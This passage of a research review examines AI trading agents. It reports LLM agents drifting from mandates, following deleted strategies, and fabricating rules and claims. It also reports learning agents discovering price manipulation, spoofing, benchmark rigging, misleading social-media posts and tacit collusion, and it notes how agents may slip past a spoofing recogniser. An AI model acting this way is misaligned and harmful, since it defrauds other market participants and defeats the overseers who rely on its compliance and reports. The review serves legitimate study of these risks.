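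Another appendix says the system prompt is provided only once, at the start of the session, which could suggest a running conversation. The experiment's code would show whether it was one. If the formula is right, however, the prompt on day 200 is about as long as on day 1, so the mandate makes up about the same share of it.

The effects of daily trades do accumulate in the portfolio. Suppose an agent starts fully in cash and spends 1% of its remaining cash on stock every day. It holds 61% in cash after 50 days, 37% after 100 and 13% after 200. A conservative agent doing this moves steadily away from its target of 100% cash, even though it makes the same decision every day.

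This example reproduces a pattern that looks like delayed fading. If agents with all three targets buy at this rate, their average gap in the four successive 50-day periods is 0.36, 0.29, 0.34 and 0.39. The early decline comes from the balanced and aggressive agents, which approach their targets before overshooting them. The baseline agents' average gap in the experiment also started to rise in the third period.

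The 4.4-fold growth has a similar problem. Safder and colleagues argue that a fixed difference in risk tolerance would produce a constant gap, but in a falling market the gap in losses would widen. Suppose one agent puts 60% of its money in stock, another puts in 40%, and neither trades again. When the price has fallen 5%, they have lost 3% and 2%, a gap of 1 percentage point. When it has fallen 22%, they have lost 13.2% and 8.8%, a gap of 4.4 points.

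The simulated crash could produce growth of about this size. If the price starts at 100 and stops falling after day 80, it is down by about 4% on average in the first 50 days and about 19% in the last 50. The gap in losses would then grow roughly fivefold even if the difference in holdings stayed constant.

The conservative agent's score of 0.903 is also hard to reconcile with slow fading. Over 200 days, that score allows for the equivalent of only about 19 days fully in cash, so the agent must have abandoned its target almost at once. The researchers extended the Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs to 800 days and concluded that the decay kept compounding, but the benefit of reminders for the conservative agent shrank from 0.173 to 0.041.

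A simpler explanation for much of the difference between the two versions is that the reminder added instructions absent from the baseline prompt. The conservative profile described an investor with a very low appetite for risk who likes index funds, bonds and established companies. It did not require 100% cash, and an agent following it could reasonably buy the only stock available. The reminder included blunter orders, such as to protect the principal and avoid volatility. The legal notice controlled for the reminder's length and position, but not for these added instructions.

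Another of the paper's tests supports this reading. The researchers replaced the personality description with two sentences that included the target cash share as a number. On all three models, the conservative agents then had a gap of exactly zero over 200 days, with or without reminders. If time alone weakened instructions, this one should have weakened too.

The benchmark therefore shows that vague profiles can leave an agent far from its intended allocation, and that blunter wording changes its behaviour, sometimes for the worse. It doesn't establish that the mandate loses influence over time. The account's risk can still drift from the mandate without anyone deciding that it should. But if earlier trades cause the drift, a rule that regularly restores the target allocation would address it more directly than repeating the instruction.

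### Drift in agents that keep their history

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on fading because its simulated portfolio managers kept a growing history, sometimes of more than 100,000 tokens. The system prompt told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and client emails then encouraged the agent to pursue the other goal, without directly ordering it to. All four models drifted from their assigned goal, but significantly less when the prompt stressed that it was their only goal.

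In a harder version, the agent pursued a temporary goal for up to 64 simulated quarters and then had to return to its main one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back almost perfectly, even after more than 90,000 tokens. The other three models drifted substantially, and they drifted more after longer temporary phases. They were worse at selling old holdings than at choosing new ones.

Arike and colleagues then tested possible causes. If distance from the instruction caused drift, filler of the same length should cause as much drift as a real history. They replaced the temporary phase with one repeated token, and drift was much lower in almost every case. Next, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that agents imitate their own past behaviour. They call this evidence only suggestive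 because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Also, an agent that copies the random strings cannot trade, so it automatically gets the worst score.

Newer models resist pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o-mini. In a second test, newer models took over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted, with its full record in their prompt. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a longer test with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old holdings.

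Some of this was due to the prompt's wording, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held. The setting also mattered. In a simulated emergency room where agents ranked patients, most models recovered from the inherited record.

Inherited drift could arise if a broker upgraded the model behind an agent but kept its conversation history. An agent might also keep following its old mandate after a customer edits it midway through a deployment. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept following the old goal. The version of Sonnet that reasons at length before answering usually switched to the new one.

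### Memory that preserves mistakes

Rebuilding the prompt for each decision avoids a long conversation, but stored notes can still bring back old errors. Suppose an agent sells a stock, the price rises, and it records the lesson "never sell during a dip". The next prompt includes this note without the circumstances that produced it. If the agent follows the note and happens to profit, it may record the lesson again with more confidence.

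In the DXAP fleet, which traded mostly in paper accounts, Barton and colleagues found one agent that opened 31 of 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted. The agent was still citing the strategy three weeks later. Other agents recorded income from funding payments, although the simulator did not include such payments.

About two-thirds of the fleet's 77,269 memory operations were compactions, which are meant to condense the notes, but 40% of the compactions made the file longer. Agents that wrote to memory more often tended to have worse results, but the correlation was weak (−0.20). It doesn't show that the notes caused the losses, because an agent that is losing money may have more to write about.

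DX Terminal Pro's developers kept memory short, recent and labelled by source. They had found that fetching older passages on similar subjects often led the model to make things up, because prices, settings and strategies had changed since the agent wrote them. But removing all memory would discard useful information, such as which orders the risk software had rejected. In Xue's experiments, accurate feedback of this kind improved some models' calibration and others' returns, though in some cases false or missing feedback coincided with higher short-term returns.

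### Agents that rewrite their own rules

Xia and colleagues use "self-evolution" to mean updates that an agent manages itself and retains across decisions. In the more far-reaching form, the agent changes its strategy code or the procedure it uses to make later updates. A mandate can then disappear through a series of edits that each look reasonable. For example, an agent told to preserve capital might add a rule after a rally to keep at least 80% invested, and its next revision would build on that rule.

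Even a small risk of losing a constraint adds up over many revisions. If each revision has a 2% chance of dropping a particular constraint, and nothing restores it, the constraint has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of surviving 50 revisions. Real revisions are not independent, so this is only an illustration.

The closest trading evidence concerns agents that invented rules even though they had no permission to edit their instructions. In pre-launch tests for DX Terminal Pro, 57% of sell decisions cited rules that did not exist, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". Later prompts included the agents' stored explanations, which could reinforce the invented rules. The share of sell decisions citing invented rules fell to 3% after the developers removed legalistic language from the prompt, stated that past decisions were context rather than precedent, and banned made-up rules and thresholds.

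Agents also turned loose guidance into strict rules. Some treated permission to allocate "up to 33%" to a token as a target and paid a fee each time they traded to restore equal weights. In another test, the developers suggested how often, at minimum, agents should do nothing, as a rough guide to pace. The agents treated these minimum rates as quotas, and those with the highest trading-frequency setting traded less than those with the middle one.

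Barton and colleagues report that, in the live deployment with real money, the share of trades involving fabricated claims fell from 13.3% to 6.1% over three weeks, while the share for decisions not to trade stayed between 41% and 54%. The prompt template and model did not change during that period, and the fleet's contracts prevented agents from editing their users' strategies. These figures therefore cannot show how far an agent would drift if it could rewrite its own mandate.

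## How learning agents discover price manipulation

Fading mandates and invented rules affect agents that follow written instructions, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent learns from a reward. If that reward is profit, the agent can learn to make money by moving prices, even if its designer never thought of manipulation.

This is a case of objective misspecification, a gap between what an agent is set to maximise and what its operator or the law wants. A profit reward leaves out risk, which is why it favours leverage, and it also leaves out how the agent made the profit. Suppose an agent holds *q* shares. Its reward for the next step is

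*r* = *q* × (Δ_market + Δ_own) − costs,

where Δ_market is the price change that would have happened anyway and Δ_own is the change its own orders caused. An agent holding 1,000 shares gains $100 from a ten-cent rise in either case. The law may treat the two gains very differently, but they add the same amount to the reward.

Early in training, the agent tries actions more or less at random. If a sequence of orders happens to raise the price while the agent holds shares, and the agent sells before the price falls back, the sequence scores well and the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. The agent can learn this without any concept of deception, but only from live trading or in a simulator where prices or other traders respond to its orders. An agent trained only on recorded prices can't learn to manipulate them, because the recording stays the same whatever the agent does.

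### A round trip that profits from its own price impact

A round trip is a series of trades that starts and ends with no position. In a market without a trend, a trader normally expects to lose money on a round trip because of trading costs. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, study a simulated market in which a round trip can make money purely because its trades move the price.

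In their model, a trader buys *v*_*t* shares at step *t*, with a negative number meaning a sale. The trade moves the market price permanently:

*S*_*t* = *S*_*t*−1 + *f*(*v*_*t*) + noise, where *f*(*v*) = θ · sign(*v*) · |*v*|^δ.

The trader pays or receives *S*_*t*−1 + κ*v*_*t* per share. The κ term is a temporary cost, which makes larger orders more expensive but doesn't carry over to the next step. The exponent δ determines how permanent impact grows with order size. If δ is 1, doubling the order size doubles the price move. If δ is 0.5, doubling the order size increases the price move by only 41%, and the impact is called concave. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite a large body of measurements showing that the impact of individual trades is usually concave.

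The noise averages out to zero, so the expected cash from a round trip of *T* steps is

E[*X*] = −[ Σ *f*(*v*_*t*) × (*v*_*t*+1 + … + *v*_*T*) + κ Σ *v*_*t*² ].

The first sum multiplies each price move by the net number of shares the trader has yet to buy. If a purchase raises the price and the trader will be a net seller from then on, the product is negative, and the minus sign in front turns it into a gain. The second sum is the total temporary cost.

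For example, let θ be 1, κ be 0.55 and δ be 0.5. The price starts at $100, and the trader buys one share in each of four steps, then sells two in each of two steps. Leaving out the noise, the trades go as follows:

| Step | Trade | Market price before | Price per share | Cash | Market price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy 1 | $100.00 | $100.55 | −$100.55 | $101.00 |
| 2 | Buy 1 | $101.00 | $101.55 | −$101.55 | $102.00 |
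| 3 | Buy 1 | $102.00 | $102.55 | −$102.55 | $103.00 |
| 4 | Buy 1 | $103.00 | $103.55 | −$103.55 | $104.00 |
| 5 | Sell 2 | $104.00 | $102.90 | +$205.80 | $102.59 |
| 6 | Sell 2 | $102.59 | $101.49 | +$202.97 | $101.17 |

The trader pays $408.20 and receives $408.77, a profit of $0.57. The formula gives the same answer. The four purchases contribute 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, and the first sale takes away 2 × 1.41 = 2.83, which leaves 7.17. Subtracting the temporary cost of 0.55 × (4 × 1² + 2 × 2²) = 6.60 gives 0.57.

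When δ is 1, the trader pays the same for the purchases and receives the same from the first sale as before, but that sale lowers the price by $2 instead of $1.41. The last two shares therefore sell for $100.90 each instead of $101.49. The trader receives $407.60 in total and loses $0.60.

With concave impact, the four small purchases raise the price by $4, while the two larger sales lower it by only $2.83. The trader profits by buying in small pieces and selling in large ones, because small trades move the price more per share. The opposite pattern, buying two shares twice and then selling one share four times, loses about $4.11.

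With linear impact, four shares move the price by $4 in either direction, however the trader splits them up. The expected cash then simplifies to (θ/2 − κ) Σ *v*_*t*². In the example this is −0.05 × 12 = −0.60, and every other round trip also loses money on average. If κ were below 0.5, even linear impact would allow a profit in this model, because each trade executes before its own permanent impact moves the price. Tsaknaki and colleagues use settings that rule this out in their experiments, so any profit there comes from the concavity of the impact.

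The model treats price impact as permanent. In real markets, part of it tends to fade, which could remove some or all of the profit from a slow build-up. Tsaknaki and colleagues leave fading impact to future work.

### What the agent learned and when noise hid the profit

Tsaknaki and colleagues then trained an agent without giving it the formula or its parameters. At each of 21 steps, it received only the time, its holding and the price. Impact was strongly concave (δ = 0.1). Early in its 500 training episodes, the agent mixed purchases and sales. By the end, it bought in each of the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last one.

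The agent mainly discovered how much to trade, because the set-up determined the direction of its trades. The environment forced it to finish with no position, so the final sale was not its choice. The paper's reward formula also adds the price of each share the agent buys, although a purchase costs money. When the researchers reversed that sign, the agent sold first and bought back at the end. The agent did learn to choose the amounts well. According to the model's formula, buying equal amounts in 20 steps and selling them all in one can earn at most about 0.0005 on average, and the agent earned about that much in two of the three sets of tests.

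The tests used three levels of volatility, with 1,000 runs at each. The p-value in the last column is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the true average profit were zero.

| Volatility per step | Agent's average profit | Standard deviation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0051 | 0.001 |
| 0.003 | 0.0005 | 0.0077 | 0.01 |
| 0.0168 | 0.0011 | 0.0434 | 0.40 |

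Tsaknaki and colleagues based the highest volatility level on Microsoft's share price in April 2018. At that level, neither the agent nor a plan computed with full knowledge of the market made a statistically significant profit. The researchers conclude that high volatility prevents a trader from exploiting the opportunity.

Volatility may have hidden the profit rather than removed it. The standard deviation of the agent's results rises almost exactly in proportion to volatility, which suggests that the agent followed nearly the same plan at all three volatility levels. If so, the plan still had a positive expected profit in the most volatile market, but detecting that profit would take roughly 30,000 runs. An operator who looked only at the agent's profits would have trouble noticing that it had learned the plan.

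The researchers also compared the agent with a more traditional method, which started from the correct formula, estimated its parameters from simulated large orders, and computed the best plan from those estimates. With 500 orders, this method lost money at every level of volatility. With 5,000, it earned less than the agent at the middle level (0.0001) but more at the lowest (0.0013). An agent can therefore sometimes find a weakness in a market with less data than an analyst would need, even one who already knows the right model. A firm can't assume that its agent will miss an opportunity its own staff would struggle to find.

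### Spoofing as a sequence of ordinary actions

On an exchange, orders can affect prices before they trade. If the order book contains far more buy orders than sell orders, many traders expect the price to rise. Someone who wants to sell can take advantage of this by placing buy orders, letting others bid the price up, then selling and cancelling the buy orders.

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tested whether an agent would learn to spoof by itself. His simulated market had 1,000 simple traders who followed their own valuations and 10 fast traders who predicted price moves from the order book. He first wrote a spoofing program by hand and checked that it made money. He then trained a neural network to recognise spoofing, using the program's activity and that of honest traders. The network scores 20 consecutive actions by one trader between 0 and 1, based only on whether each action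 is an order or a cancellation and whether it concerns buying or selling. It misclassified 37 of roughly 520,000 examples it had not seen in training.

Byrd then replaced the spoofing program with a learning agent. Its reward was the dollar gain or loss on each position it closed, minus a small charge for every request to the exchange. The agent could buy immediately, offer to buy slightly below the current price, sell its shares, cancel its waiting orders, replace them with new ones, or do nothing. None of these actions is spoofing by itself. For comparison, a restricted version could only buy immediately, sell, or do nothing.

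| Agent | Average spoofing score | Average daily profit | Average daily result of the order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| All actions | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| All actions, recogniser reduces rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| All actions, recogniser changes choice of action | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

With all actions available, the agent scored nearly as high as a fixed spoofing policy that Byrd had written from the same actions (0.842), and it profited mostly from the order-book traders. The profit in the table is for waiting orders of 2,500 shares. With smaller orders, profit ranged from about $24,000 to $121,000 a day. The agent also had rare but very large losses, probably when other traders filled its waiting orders.

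Byrd tried two ways of using the recogniser to discourage spoofing. In one, he multiplied the reward for a profitable trade by 1 minus the score, so a $1,000 gain with a score of 0.755 counted as $245. In the other, the recogniser scored each possible next action together with the 19 actions before it, and the agent became less likely to choose high-scoring actions. Both methods brought the average score below 0.1.

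Byrd concludes that the guided agents earned respectable profits without learning to spoof. But they still made about 50 times as much as the restricted agent, and the order-book traders still lost nearly 50 times as much. Some of the difference may come from legitimate use of waiting orders, but the guided agents may also have kept profiting by influencing the order-book traders in ways the recogniser had not learned to classify as spoofing. A low score can't rule this out, because Byrd defines spoofing by the score, and he acknowledges that the guidance only works on behaviour the recogniser can detect. Removing waiting orders and cancellations prevented spoofing with more certainty, but it left the agent with very little profit, and many legitimate strategies need both.

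### When spoofing is the best strategy

*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) works out the most profitable strategy mathematically, which avoids relying on one simulated agent whose results could depend on details of its training. The trader in the paper is a market maker, which offers both to buy and to sell and earns the spread, the gap between the two prices. At each step it can place a small or large limit order on either side, trade immediately, or do nothing. Any unfilled limit order ends before the next step.

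They describe the tilt of the order book by

ω = (*V*_*b* − *V*_*a*) / (*V*_*b* + *V*_*a*),

where *V*_*b* and *V*_*a* are the numbers of shares on offer at the best buying and selling prices. The book is buy-heavy if ω is above 1/3 and sell-heavy if it is below −1/3. With 300 shares on each side, ω is 0. A new order to buy 900 shares raises it to 0.6, so a single order can make a balanced book buy-heavy.

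The tilt affects how quickly other orders fill. Using Nasdaq data from April 2023, Cartea and colleagues estimated the chance that a limit order at the best price fills within five seconds. These are the figures for Apple:

| Order | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 43.9% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| Buy | 62.1% | 52.1% | 46.9% |

Suppose the market maker holds two shares and would prefer to hold none. If it places a sell order in a neutral book, the order has a 47.8% chance of being filled. If it first places a large buy order, which makes the book buy-heavy, and then places its sell order at the next step, the chance rises to 58.2%. The large order is no longer in the book by then, but other traders are still reacting to it. Cartea and colleagues define this sequence as spoofing, although neither order is spoofing on its own.

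The risk is that the large order fills and the market maker ends up with more shares. The market maker's objective subtracts a penalty of α*q*² for holding *q* shares, so going from two shares to three raises the penalty from 4α to 9α. The best strategy is to sell immediately if α is high, but when α is lower, the better chance of a sale can be worth the risk.

The theorem gives conditions under which spoofing is optimal for some range of α. As the book becomes more buy-heavy, sell orders must fill more often and buy orders less often. Sell orders must also fill more often than buy orders in a buy-heavy book, and less often in a sell-heavy one. Apple meets these last two conditions. In a buy-heavy book, its sell orders fill 58.2% of the time and its buy orders 46.9%, while in a sell-heavy book the rates are 43.9% and 62.1%. All six Nasdaq stocks in the study meet all the conditions at five-second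 intervals. The result applies to any algorithm that finds the optimal strategy, but it doesn't show how often algorithms find it in practice.

The proof also relies on which actions the researchers made available to the algorithm. They call each action innocuous, but one is a large order that ends before the next step. Although they included this to keep the mathematics manageable, it gives the algorithm much of a spoof in a single action.

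A bigger uncertainty is how other traders would respond. The fill probabilities come from order books that were lopsided for any reason, and the model assumes that the market maker's large order would have the same effect. It also assumes that such an order always makes the book lopsided. *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2024), a later presentation, relaxes this second assumption and shows that the result can still hold if the order only makes a lopsided book more likely. But if traders learned to ignore large orders that quickly disappear, the advantage would shrink.

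Some sequences that count as spoofing in the proof also don't fit the usual definition, which requires an intention to cancel. In one example based on Amazon's shares, the sequence was optimal only where the market maker would benefit if its large order were filled, because it could then resell the shares quickly. The later presentation gives this a separate name, manipulation for a round-trip trade.

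The theory suggests that as the spread approaches zero, neither kind of manipulation is worthwhile for a market maker with shares to sell or buy back, because trading immediately costs almost nothing.

### Gains from benchmarks and social media posts

An agent can also profit from moving a price even if it loses money on the trades that move it. A financial benchmark is a published figure, such as a reference price or interest rate, used to calculate payments under other contracts. Suppose an agent holds a contract that pays $10,000 for every $1 rise in a benchmark based on recent trades. If it loses $500 on purchases that raise the benchmark by 20 cents, it gains $2,000 on the contract, for a net profit of $1,500.

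Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated this situation with one manipulator and many ordinary traders who had no stake in the benchmark. The manipulator used either simple strategies or strategies produced by deep reinforcement learning. Manipulation lowered its gains from trading but significantly raised its gains from the benchmark. Total gains from trading, including the manipulator's, also fell, and the researchers infer that people on the other side of the benchmark contracts would lose. The manipulator had an incentive to move the benchmark because the researchers included its outside holdings in its payoff. A real agent would have the same incentive if its reward covered a firm's whole portfolio, so a supervisor who examined only its trades could miss the reason for them.

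In another experiment, the agent could influence prices through social media posts. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a reinforcement-learning agent two outputs. One set how many shares to buy or sell, and the other was a number from −1 to 1. Software converted the number into a phrase such as "extremely negative" and prompted a language model to write a post with that attitude to the stock. A second trader read a sample of posts about once a minute and traded in the direction of the prevailing sentiment. The learning agent's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio, and it was not told what the second output did.

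One post predicted a "MAJOR MOONSHOT" for Apple. Another accused other traders of a pump and dump, in which people talk up a share and then sell it. The same post described a sale of 10,000 shares that had not happened.

Across nine securities, the agent's average daily profit was about $533 when it could not post and $803 when it could. Profit rose for seven of the nine. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to use its posts to influence the other trader for its own benefit.

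That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Results varied so much between runs that the standard deviation exceeded the average profit for every security. If all the runs were independent, the $270 difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The other trader's average loss grew by less than $3 a day, so the agent's extra profit must have come mostly from the historical orders in the simulation or from random variation. Byrd also tested the agent on the periods it had trained on. The trader reading the posts followed a fixed rule, so it could never learn to distrust them.

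### How much the agents discovered for themselves

Some experiments give an agent manipulative actions and test only when it uses them. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Martínez-Miranda and co-authors in which the agent chose from a list of honest and manipulative actions, including spoofing, and learned when these were worthwhile under different costs and penalties. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) instead builds the behaviour into the reward, by giving simulated traders credit for following price momentum and for trading a lot. Neither design can show that an agent with a simple profit target would learn to manipulate prices.

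The other experiments supply less, but each gives the agent some help:

| Study | What the designers supplied | What was left to find |
|---|---|---|
| Tsaknaki and colleagues | A compulsory round trip and a reward that set its direction | How much to trade at each step |
| Byrd, on spoofing | Ordinary orders and cancellations, and traders who react to the order book | The spoofing sequence |
| Cartea and colleagues | Large orders that end before the next step | The spoofing sequence |
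| Shearer and Rauterberg | A payoff that depends on the benchmark | Trades that move the benchmark |
| Byrd, on social media | Control over the tone of posts, and a trader who believes them | Which tone to use and when |

Byrd's spoofing experiment is the clearest case of emergent manipulation, because each action available to the agent has ordinary trading uses and the reward included only profit and costs. However, Byrd had already checked that spoofing with those actions could be profitable. Mizuta's 2020 study, which Tsaknaki and colleagues also describe, is another possible case. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies strategies and keeps the best, arrived at a pump-and-dump pattern in a simulated market with trend-following traders.

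All these results depend on how the simulated market reacts. Byrd's order-book traders kept responding to the agent's orders despite enormous losses, whereas a real firm would probably change its software or stop trading. Manipulation will look more profitable and longer-lasting than it is if the simulated traders never adapt, and spoofing would look impossible if they ignored waiting orders. A firm that tests an agent in simulation therefore needs to vary how these traders react, because an agent that behaves well in one simulated market may behave badly in another.

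There is some evidence that real traders react in exploitable ways. Cartea and colleagues cite a study of Korean exchange records that found market participants made substantial extra profits from spoofing. But none of the learning experiments described here took place in a live market, so they show that profit-seeking agents can discover manipulation under suitable conditions, not how often deployed agents do. Language models may also behave differently from agents trained on profit. In *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), two Claude models given ordinary trading tasks in a simulated market triggered conduct alerts only by trading with themselves.

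## How separate agents learn to collude

A single agent can profit by moving prices, but two or more can also profit by trading less aggressively, so that prices move less than they would under competition. Economists call this tacit collusion if the agents do it without communicating or agreeing to it. A familiar example is two petrol stations that keep prices high because each expects the other to match any cut. Traders with the same good news about a share face a similar choice, because each one's purchases raise the price the others pay.

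### A small repeated game

Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $24 more than its market price. Each places one order, and every share either of them buys raises the price both pay by $1. If trader A buys *a* shares and trader B buys *b*, A earns (24 − *a* − *b*) × *a*. The table shows A's profit, followed by B's, when each can buy either 6 or 8 shares.

| | B buys 6 | B buys 8 |
|---|---|---|
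| A buys 6 | $72, $72 | $60, $80 |
| A buys 8 | $80, $60 | $64, $64 |

A earns more by buying 8 than by buying 6, whatever B does. If B buys 6, A earns $80 rather than $72, and if B buys 8, A earns $64 rather than $60. The same is true for B. In a single round, both therefore buy 8 and earn $64 each, although they would each earn $72 if both bought 6.

This can change if they play the same game every day. Suppose both follow the rule "buy 6 until someone buys 8, then buy 8 forever". A trader who breaks the rule gains $8 once ($80 instead of $72) and then loses $8 in every later round ($64 instead of $72). Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar earned in the next round. Restraint pays if

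8 ≤ 8(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 8δ / (1 − δ),

which is true when δ is at least 0.5. If the punishment lasts only two rounds, δ must be at least 0.62. A one-round punishment is never enough, because losing $8 tomorrow costs less than gaining $8 today.

Traders on an exchange usually can't see who placed which order, but they can see the price. In the example, the price rises by $12 if both hold back and by $14 if one of them cheats, plus or minus the effect of other people's orders. If that effect has a standard deviation of $0.50, the traders can treat any rise above $13 as cheating and be right about 98% of the time. If the standard deviation is $20, the price rises by more than $13 in 48% of rounds when both hold back and in 52% when one cheats, so punishing every rise above $13 would do little to discourage cheating.

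### Two learning traders in a simulated market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether learning agents would develop this kind of restraint on their own. In their simulated market, a new short-lived asset trades in each period, like an option about to expire. Two speculators know its value *v*. Each chooses an order *x* and earns (*v* − *p*)*x*, where *p* is the price. A noise trader buys and sells at random, and another group of investors ignores news and buys when the price is below the asset's long-run average. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the speculators' and noise trader's orders.

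The speculators use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each agent keeps a table of estimated values, *Q*, for every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the last period's price, the last period's asset value and the current asset value. With 31 price levels, 10 asset values and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 cells. After each trade, the agent updates one of them:

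new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + α × (profit + ρ × highest *Q* in the next situation).

Here α = 0.01 is the weight on the latest experience, and ρ = 0.95 is the discount factor. The agent usually picks the order with the highest *Q* but sometimes tries a random one, and these random trials become rarer over time. It has no information about who else is trading or how its profit arises.

To measure collusion, Dou and colleagues compare the agents' average profit π with two benchmarks, the competitive profit π_*N* and the profit π_*M* that each would earn in a perfect cartel:

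Δ = (π − π_*N*) / (π_*M* − π_*N*).

In the small game above, the competitive profit is $64 and the cartel profit is $72, so an average profit of $70 would give a Δ of 0.75. Dou and colleagues found about the same average Δ across 1,000 simulations with little random trading and many investors who ignored news. Despite this high Δ, profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel would not have earned much more. The market also became less liquid, and its prices reflected less of what the speculators knew.

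### Punishment and learning bias

The agents restrained themselves for different reasons depending on how noisy the market was. With little noise, they punished aggressive trading. When Dou and colleagues forced one agent to place a larger order for one period, it earned more in that period and the other agent earned less. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual, and they responded the same way, but more weakly, in the period after that.

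They also reacted to price moves that neither had caused. An unexpected random order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual order had no effect on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all triggered about equally aggressive trading, as you would expect if the agents punish once the price passes a threshold. In the most convincing test, the agents could not use the last price, so they had no way to detect cheating, and Δ fell to zero.

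Two agents can learn to collude without any concept of punishment. Early in training, when both trade mostly at random, large orders earn the most. As random trials become rarer, both agents place large orders, and the estimated value of those orders falls. Eventually, small orders look better in periods that follow a moderate price move. Both agents then place small orders, which keeps price moves moderate and profits high, so the habit reinforces itself. After a strong price move, large orders still look best, so any deviation that causes such a move is followed by a burst of aggressive trading.

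With a lot of noise, the price reveals little about the other agent's order, and this kind of punishment disappears. When the researchers forced one agent to deviate, the other didn't react. Yet profits stayed above the competitive level because both agents had wrongly learned to avoid large orders.

In the small game, if B buys 6 shares, A earns an average of $80 from a large order of 8 shares and $72 from a small order of 6. If bad luck lowers A's estimate for the large order to $65, A switches to the small order and rarely tries the large one again, so the estimate stays too low. If good luck raises the estimate to $95, A keeps choosing the large order until experience brings the estimate back to about $80. Large orders are also more prone to underestimates that last, because the same random price move changes the profit on 8 shares by a third more than the profit on 6. Each agent would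 gain by trading more, but the two together benefit from the error. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, or "artificial stupidity".

| Random trading | Investors who ignore news | What keeps profits high |
|---|---|---|
| Little | Many | Punishment |
| A lot | Many | Learning bias |
| Little or a lot | Few | Learning bias |

The result in the last row arises because a market maker facing few such investors concentrates on inferring the asset's value from the orders it receives. Informed speculators must then trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, so the price contains too little information about their orders for punishment to work.

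As noise increases, Δ first falls because punishment becomes less reliable, then rises as the learning bias grows. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a later summary, says there is no collusion at intermediate noise levels, but the working paper reports that Δ stays above zero at every noise level. The summary also describes follow-up work in which agents that plan ahead push a price up together and then sell to traders who follow the trend.

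Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so it can't occur without agreement or intent. This is partly a dispute about words, since Dou and colleagues define collusion by profits and behaviour. But the objection is stronger against the learning bias, which even some economists would not count as collusion because it involves no punishment. The distinction between punishment and the learning bias also affects the remedy, since Dou and colleagues warn that limiting an algorithm's memory or complexity might prevent punishment but make the learning bias worse.

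Tran and Yu (2026) provide a partial check in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, using their own Q-learning traders. At a moderate noise level, the agents closed 86% of the gap between competitive and cartel trading, but neither reacted when the other deviated, and deviating was profitable. Agents that cared only about the current period traded even less. They had no reason to fear punishment, so learning bias must have caused their restraint. With little noise, the agents did respond to deviations, but too weakly to make them unprofitable. The market that Tran and Yu describe has no investors who ignore news, so these results may not contradict Dou and colleagues, but they suggest that effective punishment depends on fairly specific conditions.

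### Market makers that competed

Other experiments have tested market makers, which could collude by keeping their spreads wide. *Reinforcement Learning in Simulated Financial Markets* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, trained two market makers in a simulated order book. Each learned how wide to set its spread, how far to shift its prices and how many shares to offer. They traded with each other, with a noise trader and with a learning trader that had better information about the asset's value.

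Liu and colleagues found no evidence of collusion. The market makers earned little, often adjusted their prices in opposite directions in the same situation, and narrowed their spreads when they held a normal amount of stock. These results point towards competition but don't rule out collusion. The market makers could have earned little because they lost money to the better-informed trader, and colluding firms can divide up the market rather than behave identically. The researchers did not compare profits with a cartel benchmark or force one market maker to deviate.

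*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) also reports competition. In a zero-sum setting, where one agent's gain is the other's loss and neither can benefit from cooperating, one agent captured much of the order flow and narrowed the average spread. A more general self-interested agent also won a dominant share of the market, but reduced its rivals' rewards by less.

### Language-model traders

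Language models start with knowledge of markets and strategy, so they might learn to collude without millions of practice rounds. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which agents based on GPT-4 quickly set prices above the competitive level, and small changes to the prompt raised or lowered those prices. In another experiment, agents reached stable tacit collusion near the monopoly price when software automatically improved their prompts.

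In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) placed language-model buyers and sellers in a market where both sides could make offers. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other, though collusion through messages is no longer tacit. Regulatory oversight reduced collusion, while pressure to earn more made it start sooner and go further.

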